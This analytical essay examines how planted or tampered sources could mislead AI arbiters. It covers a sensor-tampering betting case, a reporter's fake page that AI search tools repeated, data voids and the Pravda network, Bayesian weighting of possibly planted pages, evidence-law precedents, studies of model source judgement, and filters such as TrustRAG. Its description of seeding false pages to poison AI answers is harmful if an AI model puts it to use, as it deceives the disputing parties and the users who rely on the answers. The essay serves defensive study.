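Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris's daily high temperature with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by France's national weather service, Météo-France. On 6 April 2026, the station recorded 22°C at around 7 p.m., after an afternoon that averaged 18°C. On 15 April, the reading peaked at 18.8°C and fell to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount.

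NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader put $119 on a higher temperature on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The stake was about twenty times the trader's usual one, and the trader later deleted the account. Another bet, on the 6 April spike, won $14,000, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

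Weather enthusiasts noticed the spikes first. Members of Infoclimat, a French association of amateur and professional weather watchers, reported both to Météo-France, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay out automatically when a station records a certain value. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump on 15 April. Météo-France then inspected the station and complained to the airport police of tampering. In a statement to DL News, a site that covers cryptocurrency, it cited the data and "physical findings" on one of the station's instruments.

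The method is still unknown. The popular theory is that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* describes the sensor as standing on a public road, where it would be easy to reach. If the theory is right, the equipment cost less than the bet. Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, on 19 April. The press reports do not mention any reversal of the payouts.

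The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to the national office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. No arrest seems to have been made public. In July ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because its betting is illegal in France. ANJ also noted that the sensor case had shown that the site did not verify its users' identities. The lack of verification will probably make it harder for investigators to connect a deleted account to a person.

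### From bets to arbitration

The false entry in the map case appeared on the institute's own website, and the 22°C reading came from an official weather station. An AI arbiter that checked the page's address, its date and the publisher's reputation would have found nothing wrong. Such checks help against a fake roofing guide on a two-week-old site, but not when someone has altered a trusted source.

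Comparison with other sources would have helped in both cases, because rival maps and nearby weather stations existed. It would have helped less with the missile, because the main conflicting source was the military's daily report, which did not mention a strike. That omission could mean that the missile was intercepted or that the military did not think a hit on an empty wood was worth listing.

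The two known winning bets on the Paris temperature brought in about $35,000 altogether, an amount that could be at stake in an ordinary dispute over building work. If someone did heat the sensor, a sum of that size was enough to make them interfere with equipment that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on.

Bets tempt people to cheat in a way that arbitration doesn't, because long odds multiply a small stake. Ignoring the risk of prison, someone who risks $119 to make $21,398 profits on average if the trick works more than about once in 181 attempts (119 / 21,517 ≈ 0.55%). A builder who disputes a $20,000 claim can't turn it into $3 million by cheating. Strangers can also place bets after the event, as they did with the missile, while an arbitration has only two parties, which leaves far fewer people with a reason to cheat.

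But far fewer people check the sources in a private arbitration, too. Traders who had lost money spotted the false advance on the map, and hobbyists, forecasters and an insurance specialist were watching the airport sensor. The homeowner is probably the only person who would examine a page about the minimum slope of one roofing membrane, and only if the arbiter disclosed it.

The timing also differs. Someone who wants a false temperature has to heat the sensor on the day, before the reading is recorded. The false advance on the map only had to stay up until the payout, apparently a matter of hours. A web page about a product or a past event can be changed for as long as the dispute lasts, which may be months, and a party who controls the page can restore the old text once the award is signed.

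Of these cases, Hallali's insurance policies are probably the closest to a private contract. They pay without proof of loss when a named station records a specified value, so a policyholder gains from a false reading just as a bettor does. A builder would also gain from a false reading if a building contract extended the deadline for every day of heavy rain at a named station.

### One false page and two AI search tools

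In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easy it is to plant a falsehood in AI search tools' answers. He wrote an article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place, and listed other reporters below him, some real (with their permission) and some invented. The work took about twenty minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

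Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. Google repeated it in its Gemini app and in the AI Overviews at the top of its search results, in wording very close to Germain's. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page, and one test of one claim is not enough to tell.

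Germain published a second article, about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. After his BBC report appeared, Scientific American interviewed him in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview, the presenter typed the subject into Google and read out an AI Overview that described the officers as real. Google had already told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it.

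These demonstrations don't give a success rate. The wording of the question also made the deception easier. Someone who asks which technology journalists eat the most hot dogs assumes that a ranking exists, and only Germain's page offers one. An arbiter's question would more likely be whether a claim is true, which leaves room for doubt. But Germain used no special technique. He did not test his page against a model beforehand or spread false answers over several sub-questions, as the laboratory attackers did.

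Companies already do much the same in earnest. Germain found AI tools repeating a cannabis brand's claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and using promotional press releases to answer questions about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold investments. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product or service of some kind, and in about 44% of cases cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. Some of these pages are ordinary advertising and may have been written without any thought of AI. That makes little difference to a party who has to argue against the company. For example, a roofing supplier has a stake in its own list of the best membranes for low slopes, even if it wrote the list long before a dispute about a leaking roof.

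A later attempt to copy the hot dog experiment failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a more recent contest, but the AI tool still named Germain as the winner. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If so, the first planted story has an advantage over later ones, and even a denial can make it more prominent.

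The tools eventually changed their answers. When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical ranking of four well-known reporters and, after further questions, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. By then, ChatGPT could find international press coverage of the hoax. A false page about one builder's membrane would get no such coverage, and the arbiter would have signed the award long before any correction.

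### Data voids

Google's figures show no searches for Germain's subject, and nobody had written about it, so his page had no competition. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd coined the term "data void" for a search on which little or no relevant material exists. Whoever publishes first can then supply most of what people find.

A void makes a planted page more likely to be read and believed. If only two genuine pages on the subject exist and the model reads five, three places are free, and the builder's page takes one of them even if it matches the query badly. Little or nothing else the model reads will contradict it. A void also makes it much easier for a new site to rank well in search, because it has few or no established competitors, such as a manufacturer's site, that it would struggle to outrank.

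The facts of small disputes often fall into voids because hardly anyone but the parties has a reason to write about them. Millions of pages discuss Plato, Germain's own example of a subject on which AI tools do well. Perhaps a few dozen mention this membrane, two or three give its minimum slope, and none record what the homeowner told the builder on 3 March. The size of a claim also matters. Lawyers, journalists and trade bodies would write about a defect that ruined a thousand roofs, but only the people arguing over a single leaking roof in a small town would write about that.

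A party can also create a void. Golebiewski and boyd describe people who coin a phrase, fill the web with pages about it and then get others to search for it. The builder could do the same by publishing pages about the nonexistent exemption for sheltered roofs and relying on it in the response to the claim. A diligent arbiter would look up the exemption and find only the builder's pages, whereas one that searched just for the membrane and its slope would probably have found the manufacturer's guide.

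### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be the largest attempt to influence AI answers through the web. It is a group of roughly 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read these sites, so some researchers suspect they are aimed at the programs that collect training text for language models, or at the search tools that models use.

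NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their replies. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put their own questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to point out that the claim was unproven or false. The chatbots cited the network mostly when answering narrow questions that better sources had not covered.

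The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. NewsGuard started from specific falsehoods that the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for help spreading it. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The lower figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see.

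An arbiter differs from an ordinary user, however, because it asks narrow questions on subjects that few people cover, and one of the parties may well have phrased them. If Alyukov and colleagues are right that gaps in coverage account for the citations, their result is reassuring for questions about the news but rather worrying for disputes over little-covered matters, such as a leaking roof.

NewsGuard also repeated a broader test of how ten chatbots respond to false claims in the news. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes much of this to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events that they had previously declined. The small open model likewise stopped abstaining when it could search all of Wikipedia.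 In 2025, the share of replies repeating a false claim ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for the worst chatbot, and all ten companies have since replaced or updated their models.

### Wikipedia articles and Irish judges

A randomised experiment shows that human decision-makers also absorb what happens to be online. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 new Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. Because chance decided which cases got an article, any later difference in how often judges cited the two groups of cases was very probably due to Wikipedia.

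The cases with articles gained over 20% more citations. Nearly all the increase came from the High Court, whose judges have heavy caseloads, and hardly any from the courts above it. The effect was strongest where a judge cited the case to support an argument. The judgments also contained traces of the articles' wording, which suggests that judges or their assistants had read the articles, or that lawyers had read them and passed the wording on.

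The students were trying to be accurate, so nobody planted anything false. The experiment concerned points of law, which judges may research for themselves, and a citation doesn't prove that the article changed who won. But the students influenced the judges' reasoning even though they were anonymous to the judges and had no standing in the cases. A party who expects to litigate a point could write such an article as easily as a student can. There is no well-known case of a litigant who did this and then relied on the page, although Wikipedia records every edit and an opponent could search the page's history for signs of it.

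This situation closely resembles a data void. Before the experiment, these decisions had no Wikipedia article, so a busy judge who wanted a summary had to read the judgment or find a commentary. A short, clear, free account then appeared at the top of the search results.

### Why there is no known case against an AI arbiter

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of how often parties would try, because hardly any AI arbiter in real use has been worth planting a page for. The American Arbitration Association's service decides from what the parties submit, so a planted web page can reach it only as an exhibit. Objection gathered evidence from outside and from the public, but it was online for about six weeks.

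A successful attempt might also stay hidden. The map, the missile report and the airport sensor became news because the sources were public and people with money at stake could inspect them. Arbitration is usually private, and a homeowner who loses because of a convincing planted roofing guide may conclude that the builder was right. If only one planting in twenty ever became public, and parties had planted pages in ten cases so far, there would still be about a 60% chance that we had heard of none of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

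## How much should a source of unknown origin count?

A page that an interested party may have planted is still evidence, but usually much weaker evidence than its content suggests. How much weaker depends on how likely planting is compared with the chance that honest error would produce such a page. An arbiter can rarely know how likely planting is, but it can narrow the range by checking who gains from the page, when it appeared and who could edit it.

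### The weight of one page

Suppose the builder claims that the manufacturer approves the membrane for this roof, and a search turns up a page that supports the claim. Let a be the probability that a genuine supporting page turns up if the claim is true. Let b be the probability that one turns up if the claim is false, because somebody made an honest mistake. Let s be the probability that the builder plants a supporting page, and assume for now that s is the same whether the claim is true or false.

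If the claim is true, the arbiter can find a supporting page in two ways. Either the builder planted one, which has probability s, or the builder did not and a genuine page turned up anyway, which has probability (1 − s)a. The same reasoning applies if the claim is false, with b in place of a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

LR = [s + (1 − s)a] / [s + (1 − s)b]

All the values in this example are invented. If a = 0.6, b = 0.05 and planting is impossible, the ratio is 12, and an arbiter that initially gave the claim a 50% probability should raise it to 92%. With the same a and b, if s is 0.2, the ratio is about 2.8 and the probability rises only to 74%. If s is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.5 and the probability rises to 60%.

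Most of the loss comes at small values of s. At s = 0.05 the ratio has dropped to 6.4, because a 5% chance of planting roughly doubles the chance of finding a misleading page. As a rule of thumb, a page loses about half its weight once planting is as likely as honest error. So planting most reduces the weight of sources in which honest mistakes are rarest, which are the ones an arbiter would most like to rely on.

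The ratio also cannot exceed 1/s, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least s. If the builder had a 20% chance of planting the page, the ratio should be at most 5, however authoritative the page looks. Test reports and certificates on the page do not raise that limit unless they are hard to fake.

### When a favourable page counts against the claim

Parties are probably more likely to plant a page when their claim is false, since a builder who has the manufacturer's written approval can simply file it. Suppose builders plant a page 5% of the time when the claim is true and 70% when it is false. A supporting page then turns up with probability 0.62 if the claim is true and 0.715 if it is false. The ratio is about 0.87, so finding the page should make the arbiter slightly less confident in the builder's claim.

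A 70% rate of planting seems high, but much lower rates have the same effect when the fact is obscure. Suppose a genuine page about this membrane would turn up 10% of the time when the claim is true and 1% of the time when it is false. Planting rates of 2% when the claim is true and 20% when it is false then bring the ratio down to about 0.57. In a data void, where hardly anyone has a reason to publish, the existence of a page that answers exactly the disputed question is itself one reason to suspect it.

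An arbiter should be slow to count a suspicious page against the party it favours. People who are in the right also plant evidence when they can't prove their case. The bettors who pressed Emanuel Fabian to rewrite his missile report, for example, may have been correct about the missile. And if an arbiter punished the builder for every suspicious page in the builder's favour, the homeowner could publish a clumsy fake that favoured the builder and wait for the arbiter to find it. Without evidence of who wrote a page, it is safer to let the ratio fall towards 1 but not below it.

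### Three pages that agree

Corroboration normally strengthens the evidence a great deal. If three pages each have a likelihood ratio of 12 and are independent, their combined ratio is 12³, or 1,728. Independent here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, the appearance of one page doesn't make the others any more likely. This is far from true when one person could have written all three.

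Suppose a party plants all three pages with probability 0.2, and otherwise plants none. The ratio becomes

[s + (1 − s)a³] / [s + (1 − s)b³] = (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.216) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.000125) ≈ 1.9

So three agreeing pages are weaker evidence than one, which had a ratio of 2.8. If the claim is true, three genuine pages would turn up only 22% of the time (0.6³), whereas a planter supplies all three every time, so the second and third pages make it more likely that the first was planted. Extra pages help slightly when a fact is well documented. If a genuine page would turn up 95% of the time, one page has a ratio of 4.0 and three have 4.4, still under the ceiling of 5.

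One page that the party could not have planted counts for more than any number of pages that it could have planted. That one page has a ratio of 12 by itself, and about 29 together with two of the doubtful pages.

The cost of the new roof shows what this can do to a case. Suppose the homeowner claims $20,000, the builder replies that the local price is $12,000, and the arbiter starts out thinking the two figures equally likely. It finds a roofer's blog, a cost guide and a forum post that all put such a roof at about $20,000. The builder has filed a genuine quote for $12,000, which is three times as likely if the builder's figure is right. Suppose also that a, b and s have the same values as before. (Again, these numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured them for roof prices.)

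If the arbiter treats the three pages as independent, the odds in favour of the homeowner's figure are 576 to 1 (1,728 / 3), and the builder's quote hardly matters. If it allows for a 20% chance that the homeowner arranged all three, the odds fall to 0.62 to 1 (1.86 / 3). The homeowner's figure then has a 38% chance of being right, so the builder wins on this point.

Pages can also depend on one another without dishonesty. Online cost calculators often start from the same national figures, so they make the same mistakes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote the standard result that k estimates of a quantity are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones if their errors are normally distributed and equally large, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, three calculators are worth 1.5 independent estimates and ten are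 worth 1.8, and adding more never raises the total above two.

### Judging how likely planting is

Nobody has measured how often parties to disputes plant pages, so any value of s is a guess, though some guesses are better than others. Courts have long dealt with statements by people who had a reason to shape them, and the rules they developed can help an arbiter choose a value. Those rules mostly decide whether a court may hear a piece of evidence, and arbitrators usually don't have to follow them. But the reasons behind the rules apply just as well to how much weight the evidence deserves.

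An arbiter can start by asking who gains from a source's claim. If the builder's own website gives the minimum slope as two degrees, the builder had no reason to invent that figure and s is close to zero. American courts reason the same way when they admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. Outsiders can have a stake too. A distributor who sells the membrane gains from a generous figure even without knowing about this roof.

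A source's date helps because people can't shape evidence for a dispute they don't expect. The traditional legal term is *ante litem motam*, Latin for "before the dispute arose". In the *Berkeley Peerage Case* (1811), English judges advised the House of Lords not to hear relatives' statements about a family's history made after a controversy over it began. The US Federal Rules of Evidence dropped this condition for admitting family history, and the drafters explained that timing was better treated as a matter of weight. An AI arbiter has no jury to protect, so it too can consider timing when deciding how much weight to give a source, rather than exclude sources that appeared after the dispute began.

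However, the relevant date may be earlier than the quarrel. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a witness's earlier statements can answer an accusation of making up a story only if the witness made them before the alleged motive to lie arose. The builder's motive may date from the contract rather than the first leak, so a page that existed before the builder took the job is much better evidence than one that only predates the homeowner's first complaint.

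Purpose matters as well as timing. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose from a collision at a railway crossing. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway manager and a state official, and he died before the trial. The railway argued that the court should admit the statement as a business record because it took such statements in the regular course of its business. The Supreme Court disagreed because the primary use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading".

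Under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), a court can admit a record if someone who knew about the event supplied the information at around the time it happened, and if the business regularly made and kept such records. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. A business depends on its routine records to send bills and pay staff, so false ones tend to cause it trouble. If the builder logs every phone call on every job, the log is fairly good evidence of what happened on 3 March. A page headed "Summary of communications with the client", written after the homeowner demanded a new roof, is weaker evidence, like the railway engineer's statement.

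An arbiter also needs to know who could have edited a source. In *United States v. Jackson* (2000), prosecutors accused Angela Jackson of sending racist mail as part of a scheme against the parcel company UPS. She offered web postings in which white supremacist groups appeared to take responsibility for the mail. The trial judge refused to admit the postings, and a federal appeals court agreed, because Jackson had not shown that the groups wrote them. She was also a skilled computer user who could have added them to the groups' websites herself. It was enough for the court that she could have done this and offered nothing to rule it out, and it made no finding that she had.

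An independent archive can reduce this doubt. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), another appeals court accepted the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages after an employee explained how the non-profit library makes them. A copy from before the contract would show that neither party had altered the manufacturer's installation guide since then, but it would not show who wrote an anonymous roofing guide. An insider can also make unauthorised changes at a trusted publisher, as happened with the advance added to the Ukraine war map.

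Independence is harder to check than it looks. Two outlets can share one source, and a reader who compares only the outlets' names will count it twice. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Of the 150 matching pairs they examined, 123 were related. In 52 of these, both outlets had run the same news agency story, and in 40 they had the same owner. Another 22 pairs shared licensed material, eight reproduced the same press release, and in one pair an outlet had republished the other's article.

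A better check compares the sources' authors, their publishers and what the authors relied on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from how Islamic scholars assess chains of people who passed on a saying. In its worked example, two physics textbooks counted as independent because they had different authors, publishers and upstream sources, and came from different decades. English Wikipedia and its simplified-English version were less convincingly independent, even though separate communities edit them. For the roof, an arbiter would ask where each price guide got its prices.

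The last thing to consider is how much it would cost to plant the source, compared with what the party could win. If a favourable page would raise a builder's chance of defeating a $20,000 claim by ten percentage points, it is worth about $2,000 to a builder who ignores the risk of exposure. An anonymous article costs far less. Getting a false figure into the manufacturer's own guide would probably cost more, because an employee there would have to risk their job. The same page may therefore deserve more weight in a dispute over $500 than in one over $5 million.

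The table below applies these considerations to four pages that support the same claim, again with a = 0.6 and b = 0.05. The values of s are only plausible guesses.

| Page | Reason for the estimate | s | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's guide, archived before the contract | Neither party could easily have changed it | 1% | 10.2 |
| Distributor's product page, unchanged for three years | The distributor gains from sales but not from this dispute | 5% | 6.4 |
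| Local roofer's blog post, a month after the first complaint | The roofer may be doing a friend a favour | 20% | 2.8 |
| Anonymous guide on a two-week-old site | Cheap to make, and nobody else needed it | 50% | 1.5 |

### Whether models care who wrote a page

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a contentious yes-or-no question with two paragraphs from the web, one for each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model followed. Relevance to the question mattered a lot, while features that people tend to look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. What a model said when asked whether it found a paragraph persuasive was also a poor guide to which paragraph it would follow. If this is still true of models, an arbiter's stated reasons for trusting a page may not be the real ones.

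Later models do respond to the name of a source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. It attributed each version to an invented source, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

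This ranking is sensible if the labels are true, but anyone can write a label. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the text authenticates that origin. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also preferred information with any named source to information with none. The builder could benefit from this preference by adding an invented author and institute to the roofing guide.

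Models may also recognise a bad source and repeat it anyway. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, wrote about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy tracts. When a reliable document and a slightly different unreliable one both answered a question, the better models mostly followed the reliable one. When only an unreliable document, such as a piece of fan fiction, contained an answer, every model repeated that answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, even though the models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if unsure.

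All the models could identify the better kinds of source. Those that reasoned step by step did best, apparently because they wrote down a judgement of each source and could then use it. Newer models reason more and would probably do better. The weakness still matters for small disputes, because a planted page in a data void is often the only answer available.

Telling an encyclopedia from fan fiction is also much easier than most of the judgments an arbiter would have to make. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested models on an artificial internet, and left out moderately credible sites because models in pilot runs had trouble distinguishing them from good and bad ones. Distributors' product pages and local roofers' blogs belong in that middle group. Search systems also differ in how they react to doubtful results. *DeepStress* (2026) found that some, including those built on GPT models, more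 often searched for a particular site or source when the documents they found seemed untrustworthy, while others hardly changed their searches.

### Whether models count copies as confirmation

Repetition can override a model's preference for good sources. Schuster and colleagues gave models one table from a government agency and two identical tables from social media users. The models switched to the social media version, even when both copies came from the same user. On average, their preferences moved by 34 percentage points with two users and 30 with one. When the text appeared once, in a single table that named both users, the shift was only about 6 points. The models were therefore reacting mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to assess sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

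Metales and colleagues tested corroboration more directly. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| What the model read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
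| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that all come from one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that all are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had only the reports to judge by. Accepting a claim on one report is not necessarily a mistake in that situation, but becoming much more confident after reading the same report twice more is. Llama and phi4 did this, and a note explaining that the copies shared a source made no significant difference.

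Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four models that usually followed the note, but it overcorrected. Three copies of a report should count about as much as one. The model accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, but none when given three copies with the note. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so every time there was a note, which is more reasonable.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more false claims when the reports were reworded. Even with the "unsure" option, it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. A party who plants three pages would naturally word them differently, and no note would tell the arbiter that they share an author. However, all four of these models are now fairly old or small, and the researchers allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro very little reasoning.

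Shao and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on problems with exact answers. Two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated, and gave the models the numbers needed to calculate the answer. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and one when the reports were exact copies.

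A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly in all 744 cases where the errors were independent. This made them discard real evidence, and their answers went from almost exactly right to typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of those cases, yet its answers improved a little. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

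The best current models can weigh dependent reports correctly when someone tells them how dependent the reports are. An arbiter that finds three pages about the price of a roof has to work out for itself how dependent they are. Counting agreeing pages only once would protect it against one party that planted all three, but it would also discard much of the evidence from three honest roofers who each reported their own prices.

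### Whether models treat dates sensibly

Models tend to favour recent pages, which is often the opposite of what an arbiter should do. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank 100 passages by relevance to a query, then added invented publication dates and asked again. The lowest-ranked passage got a date in 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top one. All seven models moved passages with newer dates up. The average date of the top ten moved forward by about 1.3 years for GPT-4o and by as much as 4.8 years for the weakest model, and one passage moved 95 places.

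A second test used pairs of passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. When the passage a model preferred was dated 1980 and the other 2025, the model reversed its choice up to a quarter of the time on average. Both tests measured ranking rather than verdicts, and all seven models are now old, but ranking determines which pages an arbiter reads. Fang and colleagues also point out that website owners can refresh a page's "last updated" date with a trivial edit, so a builder could make an old planted page look current as easily as fake an early date.

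Whether a newer page is better depends on the date the dispute concerns. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), models with web search answered legal questions about recent law better than questions about the law as it stood before an amendment. The evidence that the models themselves were biased toward recent law was mixed, so search results may account for much of the difference. An arbiter could make the same mistake with the roof by finding the latest installation guide instead of the edition in force when the builder laid the membrane.

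### Accusations of fakery

Once arbiters discount doubtful sources, parties have a reason to cast doubt on genuine ones. Lawyers call the benefit of doing this the liar's dividend. American rule-makers have been trying to write a rule that deals with both fake evidence and false claims that evidence is fake.

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a web page or a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party claims. This standard is low and concerns authenticity, not truth. A planted roofing guide could meet it, because the guide really is a page from the site it appears on.

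The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) has drafted a proposed Rule 901(c) for material that a party suspects was fabricated with generative AI. That party must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. If it does, the party offering the material must show that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft note explains that a bare accusation shouldn't be enough to require this proof. It cites a case in which a court refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had nothing to connect the demonstration to the messages in his case.

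The draft covers text as well as images and sound, so it could apply to a roofing guide that the builder generated with a language model. It would not apply if the builder had typed the same falsehoods by hand. This distinction makes little sense for an arbiter, who needs to know whether an interested party is behind the page. The committee is considering whether to cover all AI, but that would still leave out pages written by hand.

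The committee decided in May 2026 to keep the draft in reserve because courts had seen few such cases. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Officials now seem close to shelving the AI evidence rules altogether, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

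The low count is weak evidence that fakes are rare, since it includes only those that somebody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors charged a person based on audiovisual material that an informant had fabricated. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

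Canada has taken a similar approach without a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises guidance that judges should assess a claim of fakery using the other evidence in the case, neither accepting it just because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration. In an Ontario case cited in the guidance, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected an unsupported claim that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

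An AI arbiter could adopt the same threshold, giving a page its ordinary weight until something specific, such as a new site or a link to one of the parties, raised the chance of planting. But often the planter holds the evidence. The homeowner can see that the roofing guide is anonymous, but not who paid for the site.

### What suspicion costs honest parties

Every discount that protects an arbiter from fakes also applies to genuine evidence that looks like a fake. Suppose an honest party's claim has a 30% probability on the other evidence, and a genuine page supports it. If the arbiter thinks planting is impossible (s = 0), the page raises the probability to 84% and the party wins. At s = 0.2 the probability rises to 55%, just enough to win. At s = 0.5 it rises to only 40%, and the party loses because other people might have planted such a page.

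Discounting sources of unknown origin does the most harm to people without institutional records. Suppose the homeowner really did phone the builder on 3 March and noted the call in a paper diary. The note helps the homeowner's case, and the homeowner could easily have written it last week. The builder's job log looks much more trustworthy because the business keeps it routinely and employees use it every day. But the log will be wrong if whoever answered the phone forgot to record the call.

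The models' preference for government agencies and newspapers over individuals would add to this disadvantage. Schuster and colleagues warn that institutions can be influenced by those they are supposed to oversee, and that marginalised people's accounts are sometimes more credible than the institutional ones heard over theirs. A tenant's account of damp, for example, may be more accurate than the landlord's inspection report.

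Even official records can be rejected if a rule doesn't cover the institution that keeps them. Under the federal rules, sealed and signed public records from American states and cities need no further proof of authenticity, but records from Native American tribes do. In some recent prosecutions, the government tried to use tribal records to prove that someone belonged to a tribe, but failed to meet the requirements for business records. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed treating records from federally recognised tribes the same way as those from states and cities. The federal defenders' representative voted against this, and the defenders argue that certifying a tribal record is fairly simple and that the failures were the prosecutors' fault.

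An arbiter can avoid some of these injustices by looking for a record that neither side controls. If the homeowner's phone company can confirm a six-minute call to the builder's number on 3 March, the arbiter no longer has to rely on the diary alone. The call record would not show what they discussed, but it would make the diary's account much more likely, and the builder would then have to give another explanation for the call.

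## Can software detect or outvote planted sources?

Software can remove some planted pages, mainly those that look alike or contradict most of the other evidence. But each of these defences assumes that planted pages differ from genuine ones in a particular way, and a party who writes several pages about an obscure product can easily make that assumption false. Technical records of who published a page, and when, are harder to get around, but they don't show whether the page is true.

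### Filters that look for near-copies

An attacker who wants five false passages on one question usually has a language model write all of them, so the passages are much alike. To find them, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved documents into two groups by meaning. It discards the group whose members are closer in meaning, unless they share so little wording that the group probably contains genuine documents too. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar filter to the whole collection before any search, which an operator can do with its own document store but not with the web.

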